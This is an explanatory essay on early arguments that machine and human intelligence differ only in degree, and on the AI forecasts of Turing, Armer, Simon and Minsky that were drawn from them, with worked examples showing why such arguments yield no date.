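# Intelligence as a Matter of Degree: Early Arguments and the AI Forecasts Drawn from Them

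## Difference of degree, difference of kind, and how a date is inferred

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. In the 1960s and 1970s, many AI researchers held that human and machine intelligence differ in degree, not in kind. On this view, the machines of the day already had a little intelligence, people had much more, and enough progress along the same line would close the gap. Several forecasts of human-level machines rested on this view, or later readers thought they did. Some researchers who accepted the view declined to name a year, and those who named one disagreed widely. Philosophers and scientists have disputed the view itself since 1965.

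The terms "difference of degree" and "difference of kind" come from philosophy and are older than the computer. Two runways of different lengths differ in degree, because both have length and one has more of it. A vertebrate and an invertebrate differ in kind, because only the vertebrate has a backbone. The American philosopher Mortimer Adler used both examples in *Intellect*, a late restatement of his views that the newsletter *The Great Ideas Online* reprinted in 2020. He wrote that two things differ in kind if one has even a single property that the other lacks, and that further missing properties only make us surer of the difference. Two things can also differ in both ways, since a dog and a beetle differ in weight and only the dog has a backbone.

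Adler had offered a test for telling differences of degree from differences of kind in *The continuity of nature* (1966), the first of five public lectures at the University of Chicago. An intermediate is always possible between two things that differ in degree, such as a medium-length runway between a short one and a long one, but not between things that differ in kind, such as animals with and without a backbone.

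The best-known claim that minds differ in degree is Charles Darwin's, about humans and other animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he called the mental difference between the lowest man and the highest animal immense, but concluded that the difference, "great as it is, is certainly one of degree and not of kind". As evidence, he listed faculties that he found in at least an early form in other animals, including memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason. If self-consciousness and abstraction belong to humans alone, he suggested, they may be by-products of other advanced faculties, which themselves result mainly from the long use of a highly developed language. An ability that seems all-or-nothing might therefore have developed from abilities that vary by degree.

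### Adler's four cases

Describing that last possibility requires finer distinctions than degree versus kind. Adler drew them in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), which he based on the Chicago lectures. The philosopher Judith Economos set out his definitions, with quotations and page references, in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Four of the cases are relevant to machines.

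Two things can differ in degree only if they share a property that varies continuously. An apparent difference in kind is a large difference in degree where no intermediates happen to exist. In his first lecture, Adler illustrated this with a spectrum of light in which someone has blacked out several bands. The remaining colours look like separate kinds, but they merge again when the black bands are removed. He read Darwin's account of species the same way. Intermediate varieties die out, which makes the survivors look more distinct than they are. So the absence of anything halfway between a calculating machine and a person in, say, 1960 was not by itself evidence that they differed in kind.

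A superficial difference in kind is a real difference in kind that an underlying difference in degree fully explains. In the book's words, as quoted by Economos, "one degree is above and the other is below a critical threshold". If the underlying quantity is p and the threshold is c, anything with p above c has some further property Q, and anything with p below c lacks it. For example, water flows and ice does not, and the amount of molecular motion explains the difference.

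A difference in kind is radical when no threshold on an underlying scale adequately explains it, though the scale may still play a part. Adler's own case was the human power of conceptual thought, which he discussed in relation to the brain in *Man and machine* (1966), the fourth lecture. If the brain is sufficient for conceptual thought, humans differ from other animals only superficially. If the brain is necessary but something immaterial is also required, the difference is radical. Adler admitted in *Intellect* that he hesitated to offer any example of a radical difference from the rest of nature because he expected someone to find a difference of degree beneath it.

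Adler believed that the human difference was radical. His direct argument was that concepts cannot exist in matter, because our concepts are universal (the concept of a triangle covers every triangle) and whatever exists in matter is a particular thing. Economos had a good reply. A speaker makes one particular sound to say a word, though the word itself is an abstract type, and a brain could likewise use particular physical states to think of something universal. She also objected that unless we restrict the properties that count, everything differs radically from everything else. For instance, every object differs from every other in its exact location, and no threshold explains that difference.

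She also remarks that, by Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, although nothing about the one-armed man makes a second arm impossible. Showing that machines lack some property altogether therefore does not show whether or when they will gain it.

Adler was willing to let engineers settle the matter. In an August 1967 lecture at the Aspen Institute, he said that a machine able to converse as flexibly as a person would prove that matter can think, and hence that humans differ from the rest of nature only superficially. Repeated failure would only make it more probable that the difference is radical. He expected a decisive answer within "the next fifty or one hundred and fifty years", but he offered no rate of progress to support that range.

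For forecasting, the important distinction in this scheme is between superficial and radical differences in kind. A researcher can accept that machines entirely lack some human abilities and still expect more of the same progress to produce them, as long as a difference in some underlying quantity explains the lack.

### Turing's critical size

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed the conversational test that Adler had in mind, had already sketched what such a threshold might look like. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) he compared a mind to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor, and ideas to the neutrons that enter it. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Most human minds, he suggested, are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented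 to one prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion are "super-critical", and in these a single idea may lead to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical. He then asked whether a machine could be made super-critical.

Turing gave no equation, but the arithmetic of chain reactions provides one. Suppose that each idea prompts k further ideas on average. For k below 1, one idea leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) ideas, counting itself. That comes to 2 ideas when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. As k rises smoothly, the total stays finite until k reaches 1, where it becomes unbounded. An observer who could see the total but not k would have little evidence, as the total grew from 2 ideas to 10, that the threshold was close.

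Turing's comparison also implies that "human level" covers a wide range of the scale, though he did not draw this out. His threshold divides humanity, with most people on the same side as the animals. A forecaster therefore has to say which part of the range a machine must reach.

Turing wrote that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and he described the passage on the atomic pile as one of two "recitations tending to produce belief". But Adler told his Aspen audience that Turing claimed one could prove mathematically that a machine could learn English and play the game well enough to stand in for a person.

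### The first programs and heuristic search

By the time Adler lectured, researchers could point to working programs. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the total as 51; other accounts give 52.) Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver applied similar techniques beyond logic and mathematics. Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that improved with practice, and several groups had written chess programs.

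Much of this work relied on heuristic search, which means looking through possible solutions with rules of thumb that skip the unpromising ones. If a chess position typically has thirty legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead, counting each side's move separately, must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, lines of play. Looking six moves ahead takes 729 million. Researchers call this exponential growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger the combinatorial explosion. A program that keeps only the five most promising moves at each turn examines 625 lines at four moves and 15,625 at six, but it may discard the winning move if its rules are poor. Turing had noticed that logical reasoning also permits a very large number of next steps at every stage, and he wrote that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner".

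The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether machine intelligence can approach or surpass the human level. A program that finds proofs gives some support to a yes on the first question, at least for those who accept proving theorems as a kind of thinking, and so places a machine somewhere on the scale of intelligence. The second question also depends on how far away the human level is and how fast machines are moving towards it, neither of which can be determined from a list of proved theorems.

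### From a scale to a date

The view that intelligence is a matter of degree often combines three claims. The most modest is that machines and humans share a scale, so that both have some amount of whatever it measures. Paul Armer's continuum of thinking, from the early 1960s, is an example. A stronger claim is that the scale has one dimension, so that a single number gives the position of any machine or person. If the scale has several dimensions, a calculator can be far ahead of humans in arithmetic and far behind in conversation, and the gap between them has no single size. The third claim is that machines advance along the scale at a steady rate. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two.

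All three come into play when a forecaster turns a gap into a year. Suppose that the human level on some scale is G times the machine's present level, that it stays where it is, and that the machine's level grows by a factor r every year. After t years the machine has improved by a factor of r multiplied by itself t times, or r^t. It draws level when r^t = G. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

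t = ln G / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose an adult can recognise 20,000 kinds of household object and a program can recognise 20, so that G is 1,000. If the program's total doubles every year, the formula puts the crossing ln 1,000 / ln 2 years away, or about ten years. If the total grows by half each year, the crossing takes 17 years, and at 10 per cent a year it takes 72. Errors in G matter less when growth is fast. A tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years if the total doubles yearly, but by 24 years if it grows by 10 per cent.

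The calculation needs four things:

- a common scale, on which both the machine and the human have a position;
- a figure for each of those positions;
- a growth rate that stays stable until the crossing;
- no other missing ingredient, meaning nothing outside the measured quantity that human level also requires.

The choice of scale affects the answer. In the chess example, a computer that doubles in speed can search only about a fifth of a move deeper if it examines every line, because each further move multiplies the work by thirty. A forecaster who measures speed will report a doubling every year, while one who measures depth of search will report one extra move every five years. Depth grows by a fixed amount rather than a fixed factor, so it has no constant factor r to put into the formula.

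Even when forecasters agree on a scale, it can be hard to say where humans fall on it. In 1950 Turing reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity that differed by a factor of 100,000. If machine capacity doubled every year, it would take nearly seventeen years to go from the lowest estimate to the highest. When the difference between machines and humans is a superficial difference in kind, the forecaster also has to locate the threshold, and nobody may know where it is until a machine has crossed it.

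Stability of the rate is the most fragile of the four. Suppose the object-recognising program doubles its total in the first year as before, but each year's growth, measured in doublings, is a tenth smaller than the last: one doubling, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The infinite series adds up to ten doublings, a factor of 1,024, so the thousandfold gap still closes, but after 54 years instead of ten. A gap of 2,000 never closes, even though the program improves every year and the difference remains one of degree.

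The formula does not account for missing ingredients. It gives the date when the program will recognise 20,000 kinds of object, but seeing as well as a person also requires other abilities, such as judging distances. Suppose the program is only ten times worse than a person at judging distances, but this ability improves by 2 per cent a year. Closing that gap would take 116 years. When human level requires several abilities, the program reaches it only when the last of them does, and that may be the ability with the smallest gap today. A forecaster can avoid this problem by averaging the abilities into one index, but then the date depends on the weight given to each ability.

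Turing gave his date first and then estimated the staff needed to meet it. He had predicted that in fifty years a machine could do well at his conversational game. He thought machines were already fast enough and engineers would probably provide the rest of the hardware, so the main problem was writing the program. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate some sixty people working steadily for the fifty years might finish the job, if nothing went to waste.

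The claim that machines and humans differ in degree provides only the first item on the list, and only in the sense that it implies a common scale exists. It compares the two at one moment, so it gives no growth rate, and "more" and "less" are not measurements, so it gives neither position. If the difference is purely one of degree, machines lack no human property altogether, but a weak ability that improves very slowly, like that of the program that judged distances badly, delays the date as surely as a missing one. Nobody takes Darwin to have predicted when apes would catch up with humans, though he was certain that the two differ only in degree.

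## Paul Armer's continuum of thinking

Paul Armer ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In his essay "Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines", he proposed that thinking is a continuum on which people and machines both have a place. A bibliography on the bookseller's site JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates the RAND paper to 30 September 1960. The trade magazine *Datamation* printed a version in March 1963, and Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman included the essay that year in *Computers and Thought*, their anthology of early AI research.

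Armer wanted to win tolerance for the research. He did not expect to persuade readers who were sure that machines would never think, but he wanted them to let other people find out. Such readers were common. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalled that around the time of Turing's paper, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. He attributed this to "biological induction", presumably the inference that because only animals had been intelligent so far, only animals ever would be. People at computing conferences liked to say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good added that the computers of the time went wrong very often, but did nothing intelligent even then.

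Armer preferred to ask how much machines can think, and in which respects, rather than "Can machines think?", which seems to require a yes or a no. His continuum has n dimensions, one for each separate respect in which thinkers can differ. The position of a person or a machine is a list of n scores, one for each dimension.

Armer explained the idea by comparing thinking with transport. A jet, a ship, a Cadillac, a jeep and a walking man can all get a person from one place to another. The jet is the fastest, but the ship can carry far more cargo. The Cadillac is more comfortable than the jeep on a highway but much worse on a muddy hillside. The walking man is the slowest, but only he can climb a flight of stairs. It would be odd to ask which of the five can "really" transport people, and which is best depends on the journey.

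Armer also drew a simplified picture with only two axes, the speed of information processing and the sophistication of the processes. Computers in 1960 were far faster than people at arithmetic, while people had a much richer set of methods for solving problems. Faster hardware moves a machine along the speed axis, but if it runs the same checkers program to the same depth, it will choose the same moves sooner. Making its processes more sophisticated takes a better program. Engineers could measure speed in operations per second, but nobody had a unit for sophistication.

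### Three objections

Armer used the continuum to answer several common arguments against intelligent machines. One was invidious comparison, in which a critic picks something people do well and machines do badly, and concludes that machines do not think. On Armer's picture, the critic has shown only that people are ahead on one axis. Machines could still think, just as a jet is still a means of transport even though it cannot climb stairs.

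This is a good reply, but it applies equally to enthusiasts. Being far behind on one axis does not show that a machine cannot think, nor does being far ahead show that it is close to thinking as people do. For example, a computer that multiplies a thousand times faster than an accountant may be no nearer to understanding what the accountant says.

The argument from superexcellence judges machines against the best that any human has done. For instance, a critic might dismiss a composing program because its music is worse than Beethoven's. Most people would fail that test too, and we do not conclude that they cannot think. Humans vary along every axis, so a machine can be far below the great composers and still above people who cannot write a tune. As with Turing's critical size, human level covers a wide range, and a machine might reach the bottom of that range decades before it passes the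 top.

The argument by definition is that thinking is something only humans do, so nothing a machine does can count. No experiment can refute a definition, but Armer did not need an experiment. Using a different word for what a machine does changes neither its behaviour nor its position on any axis that measures behaviour. This reply will not satisfy someone who thinks behaviour is the wrong thing to measure.

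Arguments like these also make it easy to move the standard after a machine has met it. Armer therefore wanted researchers to name milestones in advance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the idea of a continuum in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), quoted Armer's requirements. The task must be clearly defined. It must be one that only humans can do at present, so that it is "incontestably 'thinking'", but that machines have some prospect of doing eventually. In an article excerpted by JF Ptak Science Books, the author playfully suggested that a ban on mechanical aids in chess, like the ban on bicycles in Olympic footraces, which a cyclist would win, would be a clue that researchers were approaching one of their goals.

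A milestone shows whether a machine has reached a particular point, but not how far away the next one is. Ranking milestones by difficulty does not provide a unit for measuring the gaps between them. If machines passed one milestone in 1960 and another in 1965, a forecaster could not infer when they would pass a third without knowing how the difficulty of getting from the second to the third compares with that of getting from the first to the second.

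### A limit that need not matter

Many critics held that machine intelligence must have an upper limit. Armer answered that it was irrelevant whether it did. In a passage that Dreyfus reproduced, he wrote that even if there is a boundary, "there is no evidence that it is located close to" the position of the machines of his day.

The argument is sound for his purpose. Suppose no machine can ever recognise more than 2,000 kinds of household object, when an adult recognises 20,000. Research could still make the program that recognises 20 a hundred times better. That would be well worth paying for, even though machines would always remain ten times worse than a person. So the case for funding research depends on how far today's machines are from their limit, which need not be anywhere near human level.

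Armer was also right that the machines of the early 1960s were not close to any limit, since later machines have gone far beyond them. But this does not confirm a forecast of human-level machines, because he did not make one.

His claim that there is no evidence of a nearby boundary is weaker than a claim that there is evidence of a distant one. A funder who knew nothing about the boundary could agree with him and still wonder whether the next year's work would reach it. That funder would need some record of recent improvement, which his sentence doesn't include.

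### Feigenbaum and Feldman's hurdle

Feigenbaum and Feldman took up Armer's continuum in their introduction to *Computers and Thought*. They conceded that existing programs were still at its low end, but said the important thing was to keep moving towards "the milestone that represents the capabilities of human intelligence". They asked whether there was any reason to suppose that researchers would never get there, and answered "None whatever". No evidence, argument or proof, they wrote, had ever demonstrated "an insurmountable hurdle along the continuum". Dreyfus quoted the passage, from page 8 of the anthology, and called it the "baldest statement of this dubious principle".

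Feigenbaum and Feldman claimed more than Armer had. His argument required only that the machines of the day could be improved, whereas they held that nobody had found an obstacle anywhere between those machines and human intelligence. In the household example, a limit of 2,000 kinds of object is compatible with Armer's argument but not with Feigenbaum and Feldman's hope.

The continuum also has a different shape in Feigenbaum and Feldman's version, where a low end, a direction and a milestone suggest a single road. Armer's version has no low end, because a computer can be at the bottom of one axis and near the top of another. His milestones were particular, clearly defined tasks, while theirs was the whole of human intelligence, which is not a task that anyone could set a machine. They may have meant the road only as a figure of speech, but distance and speed are much easier to imagine along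 a road than through a space with n dimensions.

Even so, they gave no year. They asked whether machines would "never" reach human intelligence, and someone who rejects "never" is claiming only that machines might reach it eventually.

### The continuum reaches hobbyists

By 1977 the idea had spread beyond research laboratories to computer hobbyists. The second volume of *The Best of Creative Computing*, a collection from a hobbyist magazine, included David Ahl's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), which he had adapted from Feigenbaum and Feldman's introduction and Armer's essay.

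Ahl gave three possible answers to the question in his title. The answer is no if thinking is exclusively human by definition, in which case a machine's behaviour could at most be "thinking-like". It is also no if thinking has a mysterious essence that nobody can investigate. It is yes if we are willing to settle the matter by experiment, comparing what computers do with the human behaviour we ordinarily call thinking. He dismissed both negative answers as dogmatic and left it to research to determine how far machines can go along the continuum.

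On its second page, the Creative Computing article points out that someone can believe machines can think without believing that any machine already matches human abilities or will do so soon. The article gives no timetable for progress along the continuum.

The article also discussed the remark, which Good had heard at conferences, that computers do only what people program them to do. It quoted an unnamed researcher who agreed that this was "indubitably true" but denied that it had the implications people usually drew from it. In his view, humans also think and learn because of a program, one that they inherit and that experience then changes. A programmer can write general rules for learning without being able to foresee their results after millions of steps. If he is right, a program can exceed its author's abilities, and the author's position on the continuum does not limit the machine's,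 though how soon any program will do so is a separate question.

Ahl's article uses aircraft in two analogies that support different conclusions. On the first page, Ahl argued that a thinking machine need not work like a brain, just as an aeroplane flies without being equivalent to a bird in every function. This fits the continuum well. The conclusion on the next page recalls that people wasted a good deal of time on machines that flapped their wings, and learned to fly once they understood, at least roughly, how air flowing over a wing produces lift. Ahl suggested that people will likewise be able to duplicate human thinking in a computer once they understand the brain's information processes.

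That prediction is conditional, and it gives no date for when the condition will be met. It also suggests a reason to distrust extrapolation, which estimates a future value from a past rate of change. Suppose an engineer had recorded how many seconds each new flapping machine stayed in the air. The trend would have been little help in predicting when aeroplanes would arrive, because they depended on a discovery that the flapping machines did not use. If thinking resembles flight in this respect, steady improvement in today's programs may be a poor guide to when the programs that matter will arrive.

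### Why the continuum gives no date

Feigenbaum and Feldman argue from the absence of any known barrier. This absence is evidence that no barrier exists only to the extent that researchers would have found one by then. Suppose someone in 1963 thought an insurmountable barrier was as likely to exist as not. If a real barrier would have had a 90 per cent chance of being found by then, learning that nobody had found one should have reduced the probability of a barrier from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If the chance was only 5 per cent, the probability should have fallen only to about 49 per cent.

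The smaller figure seems closer to the situation in 1963. The field was less than ten years old, and by the editors' own account its programs were still at the low end of the continuum. Researchers who had worked only at that end were in a weak position to say whether a barrier lay much further along.

Even a proof that no barrier exists would not have given a date, because the size of the gap and the yearly growth factor would still have been unknown.

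Armer's own version has a further difficulty because a space with many dimensions has no single threshold to cross. On his two axes, speed and sophistication, a machine might be 1,000 times faster than a person while the person's information processes are 50 times more sophisticated. (These numbers are invented, and they assume a unit for measuring sophistication.) If we score each by multiplying speed by sophistication, the machine is ahead by a factor of 20. If we think sophistication matters more and multiply by it twice, the person is ahead by a factor of 2.5, and multiplying by it three times raises that lead to a factor of 125.

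If the machine's speed doubles every year while its sophistication stays the same, it overtook the person some time ago by the first score, will do so in about 16 months by the second, and will take seven years by the third. The machine and the hardware trend are the same in all three cases, and a forecaster cannot determine which score to use from the continuum or from any measurement of the machine.

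A forecaster could avoid weights by requiring the machine to match people on every axis. The machine in the example would then never reach human level, because its sophistication does not improve. But the forecast would then depend on which axes were chosen, and Armer's approach allows almost anything to be an axis. Ahl's adaptation includes the objection that a brain is alive and a machine is not. The reply given there is to recognise a "dimension of living" on which people and machines occupy different positions.

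It is not obvious that a computer is even slightly alive. By Adler's definition, two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether. Giving the computer a score of zero on a new axis makes this look like a difference of degree. The same could be done with any property, so being able to draw the axis is no evidence that machines can move along it. Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that problem-solving programs can show the marks of creative thought "to a greater or lesser degree", and Dreyfus made a similar complaint when he wondered whether zero counted as a lesser degree.

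Treating life as one of the axes was harmless for Armer's purpose, because he wanted only to stop the objection from ending the conversation. It matters a great deal for a forecast, because if a machine must match us on that axis too, a computer that surpasses people at every intellectual task will still fall short. Forecasters therefore have to decide which axes count toward human level, a question Armer left open.

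## Simon's and Minsky's forecasts from early programs

Armer put no dates on his milestones, but Herbert Simon had already set a deadline for four of his own. On 14 November 1957, nearly three years before Armer's RAND paper, Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. (Operations research applies mathematics to decisions in business and government.) He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

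They called a problem well-structured if people can state it in numbers and solve it with a known, practicable procedure. A problem can fall short of this in three ways, according to the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). It may involve words rather than numbers, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, such as running a good school. Or there may be no practicable algorithm for solving it. Simon said that most of an executive's important decisions were closer to the ill-structured end, and that computers were beginning to handle such problems.

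He also denied that people and machines differ in kind as problem solvers. Intuition, insight and learning, he said, were "no longer exclusive possessions of humans". He claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched "the range to which the human mind has been applied". In this talk, then, human level means a range of problems. Simon expected machines to cover it in "a visible future" but gave no date for this.

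He did give a date for four narrower achievements. Within ten years:

- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs.

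Simon based these predictions on recent programs and on the speed of research. Besides the Logic Theorist, he mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed music in what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint. He warned that successful examples were still very few. He gave no figure for the speed of research, and the Logic Theorist had been running on a computer for little more than a year.

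Some of his readers objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, the RAND mathematician Richard Bellman (1958) offered would-be prophets a mock Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summarised Bellman's charge as saying that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

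Later that year, in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, Newell, Simon and their RAND colleague J. C. Shaw repeated the predictions about the theorem and the music. In a passage that Dreyfus reproduced, they added that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed to reach the necessary problem-solving power. They were extrapolating the power shown by their work on logic and chess, but they had no unit for it. In terms of the formula t = ln G / ln r, they were claiming that the gap G was fairly small, without measuring either G or the yearly growth factor r.

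### What the programs had done

The best evidence was the Logic Theorist, whose main experiment Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) described in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. They stored the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* in RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations per second, and gave the program the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute and most of the others took one to five minutes, but a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

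The program usually worked backwards from the theorem. If it wanted to prove B and already knew that A implies B, it would try to prove A instead. It looked first at known theorems that resembled the one it wanted, so it tried only about a tenth of the list. Newell and colleagues compared these problems in difficulty to high-school geometry. For one theorem, the program found a more elegant proof than Whitehead and Russell's. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the three men listed the program as a co-author of the article on their results, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

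Their experiments also gave reason for caution about extrapolation. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in one step in about ten seconds, but with only the axioms it failed. Given the axioms and one helpful theorem, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. The two extra steps made the search 90 times longer, or about 9.5 times longer per step. This figure is rough because the program had different lists to search in the two cases, but Newell and colleagues themselves remarked that the time rose sharply, perhaps exponentially, with each step. If every further step multiplied the time by 9.5, a ten-step proof would take about 200 years. On a computer that doubled in speed every two years, the program would need six and a half years of progress to find proofs one step longer in the same time.

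Simon was counting on better heuristics to overcome this growth. The Logic Theorist seemed to support him, since the best exhaustive method its designers had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for proofs that the program found in minutes. But as Dreyfus pointed out, the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics. The theorems already had precise statements and a precise goal, and Wang showed that a practical algorithm could prove them, so they were well-structured problems by Simon and Newell's own definition. The Logic Theorist's success was therefore weak evidence that heuristics could handle ill-structured problems such as setting sick-leave policies.

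The General Problem Solver followed about two years after the Logic Theorist. It used a method called means-ends analysis, in which the program compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. One problem it solved was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. People get stuck on the puzzle because halfway through, a missionary and a cannibal must row back together, which seems to move away from the goal. The puzzle is tiny compared with chess, since the people and the boat have at most 20 safe arrangements.

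Newell and Simon wrote in 1961 that the program was a good first approximation to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. In December 1962, Newell discussed the difficulties of organising it and its predecessors, and admitted that most of these difficulties were still at least partly unsolved. Dreyfus quoted both statements and thought Newell's candour was rare in the field.

Chess programs had a worse record. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote one that beat a beginner on a six-by-six board. A year later, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program took more than an hour per move, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon later judged all three programs about equally mediocre.

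The mathematician Seymour Papert, a colleague of Marvin Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought critics made too much of these defeats. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) argued that the early programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, so their results revealed little about the ideas behind them. He was probably right, but his point also counts against the forecast, because a handful of games played by buggy programs cannot show how fast machine chess is improving any more than they can show that it has stalled.

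### What became of the four predictions

Simon's ten years ended in November 1967. By then, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT could play respectable tournament chess and had soundly beaten Dreyfus, but it was far from world-championship strength. In 1997, forty years after the talk, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It never held the title, but Simon had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing, so his prediction came true.

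Claims of progress on the theorem began early. In a review of *Computers and Thought*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby announced that Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert added that no program had produced it. Minsky had proposed some rules for proving theorems in 1956, people had tried them out by hand, and the story had become exaggerated as it was retold.

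Gelernter's program did prove harder theorems than that one, though still at the level of school geometry. In 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. He pointed out that three years earlier, most people had not expected his geometry program to exist by 1960. He was extrapolating from a single three-year interval, and machines were not proving such theorems by 1963.

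A good candidate for the first important theorem came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, solved the Robbins problem, an algebraic question that had been open since the 1930s. Mathematicians can dispute whether that result was important enough, but it is harder to dispute that the prediction has come true now that AI systems produce proofs of open problems in several fields. Depending on the standard, it came true roughly thirty to sixty years late.

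Simon's prediction about music could be said to have come true in any of several decades, or not yet, because he did not say which critics had to accept the music, or how many. A judge he considered competent had already told him that ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s, the composer David Cope had a program that wrote pieces in the style of Bach, and some listeners mistook them for Bach's own.

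Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as a processor of information, which fits the looser second half of the prediction. But most theories in psychology were not programs in 1967 and still are not.

The predictions' vague wording leaves a lot of room for disagreement about how many came true. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) counts only the chess prediction as fulfilled, and that one decades late. But when the philosopher William Rapaport asked Simon for a reference (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons. His assessment is hard to accept because he had said "within ten years" four times, though he may have been right about the direction of progress.

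### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite it from his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would make the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI risk research, dates it to 1960, which would make the deadline 1980.

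The surrounding passage discusses which jobs people would still have. Simon expected this to depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker should do the tasks at which they are relatively most productive. He thought people would keep the advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, some unprogrammed problem solving and some face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon had human-level machines in mind.

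The two statements are compatible, however. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, but only a fifth as much gardening. A firm that owns the machine will use it for the books and hire a gardener, even though the machine can garden. Simon forecast that machines would be able to do every job, but he allowed that they might do some jobs too slowly or expensively to be worth using.

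No machine could do anything like that in 1980 or 1985. In 2026, AI systems write software and draft legal documents, but no machine can do all the work of a nurse or a plumber, even slowly. His guess about comparative advantage has proved much more accurate than his forecast, since work in rough surroundings and personal service are still among the hardest things to automate.

### Minsky's generation and the *Life* quotation

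Marvin Minsky's first forecast was modest. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Machines had not done so by the time he died in 2016, even if they have since, but his forecast was not wrong because he had written only that they "may."

Minsky was bolder in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. In a passage on its second page, quoted by Muehlhauser, he listed what machines had begun to do, including playing games, learning to play them, and handling abstract mathematics and ordinary-language expressions. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

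If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Computers could then beat almost anyone at chess but could not hold an open-ended conversation or reliably describe a photograph, so his prediction failed. It is much closer to being true now, nearly sixty years after he made it.

His measure, the number of compartments machines have entered, also makes progress look faster than it is. A program that handles a few carefully worded sentences has entered the compartment of language, but it may be thousands of times less capable there than a child. Machines could therefore enter most compartments in ten years and still need another fifty to reach human level in them.

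The shortest forecast attributed to Minsky, which he may not have made, appeared in a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and would then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought the timetable a bit wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years".

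Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collected the evidence from two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, and from an interview published in 1997. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out, and in the interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach while he was reporting the article, complained that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

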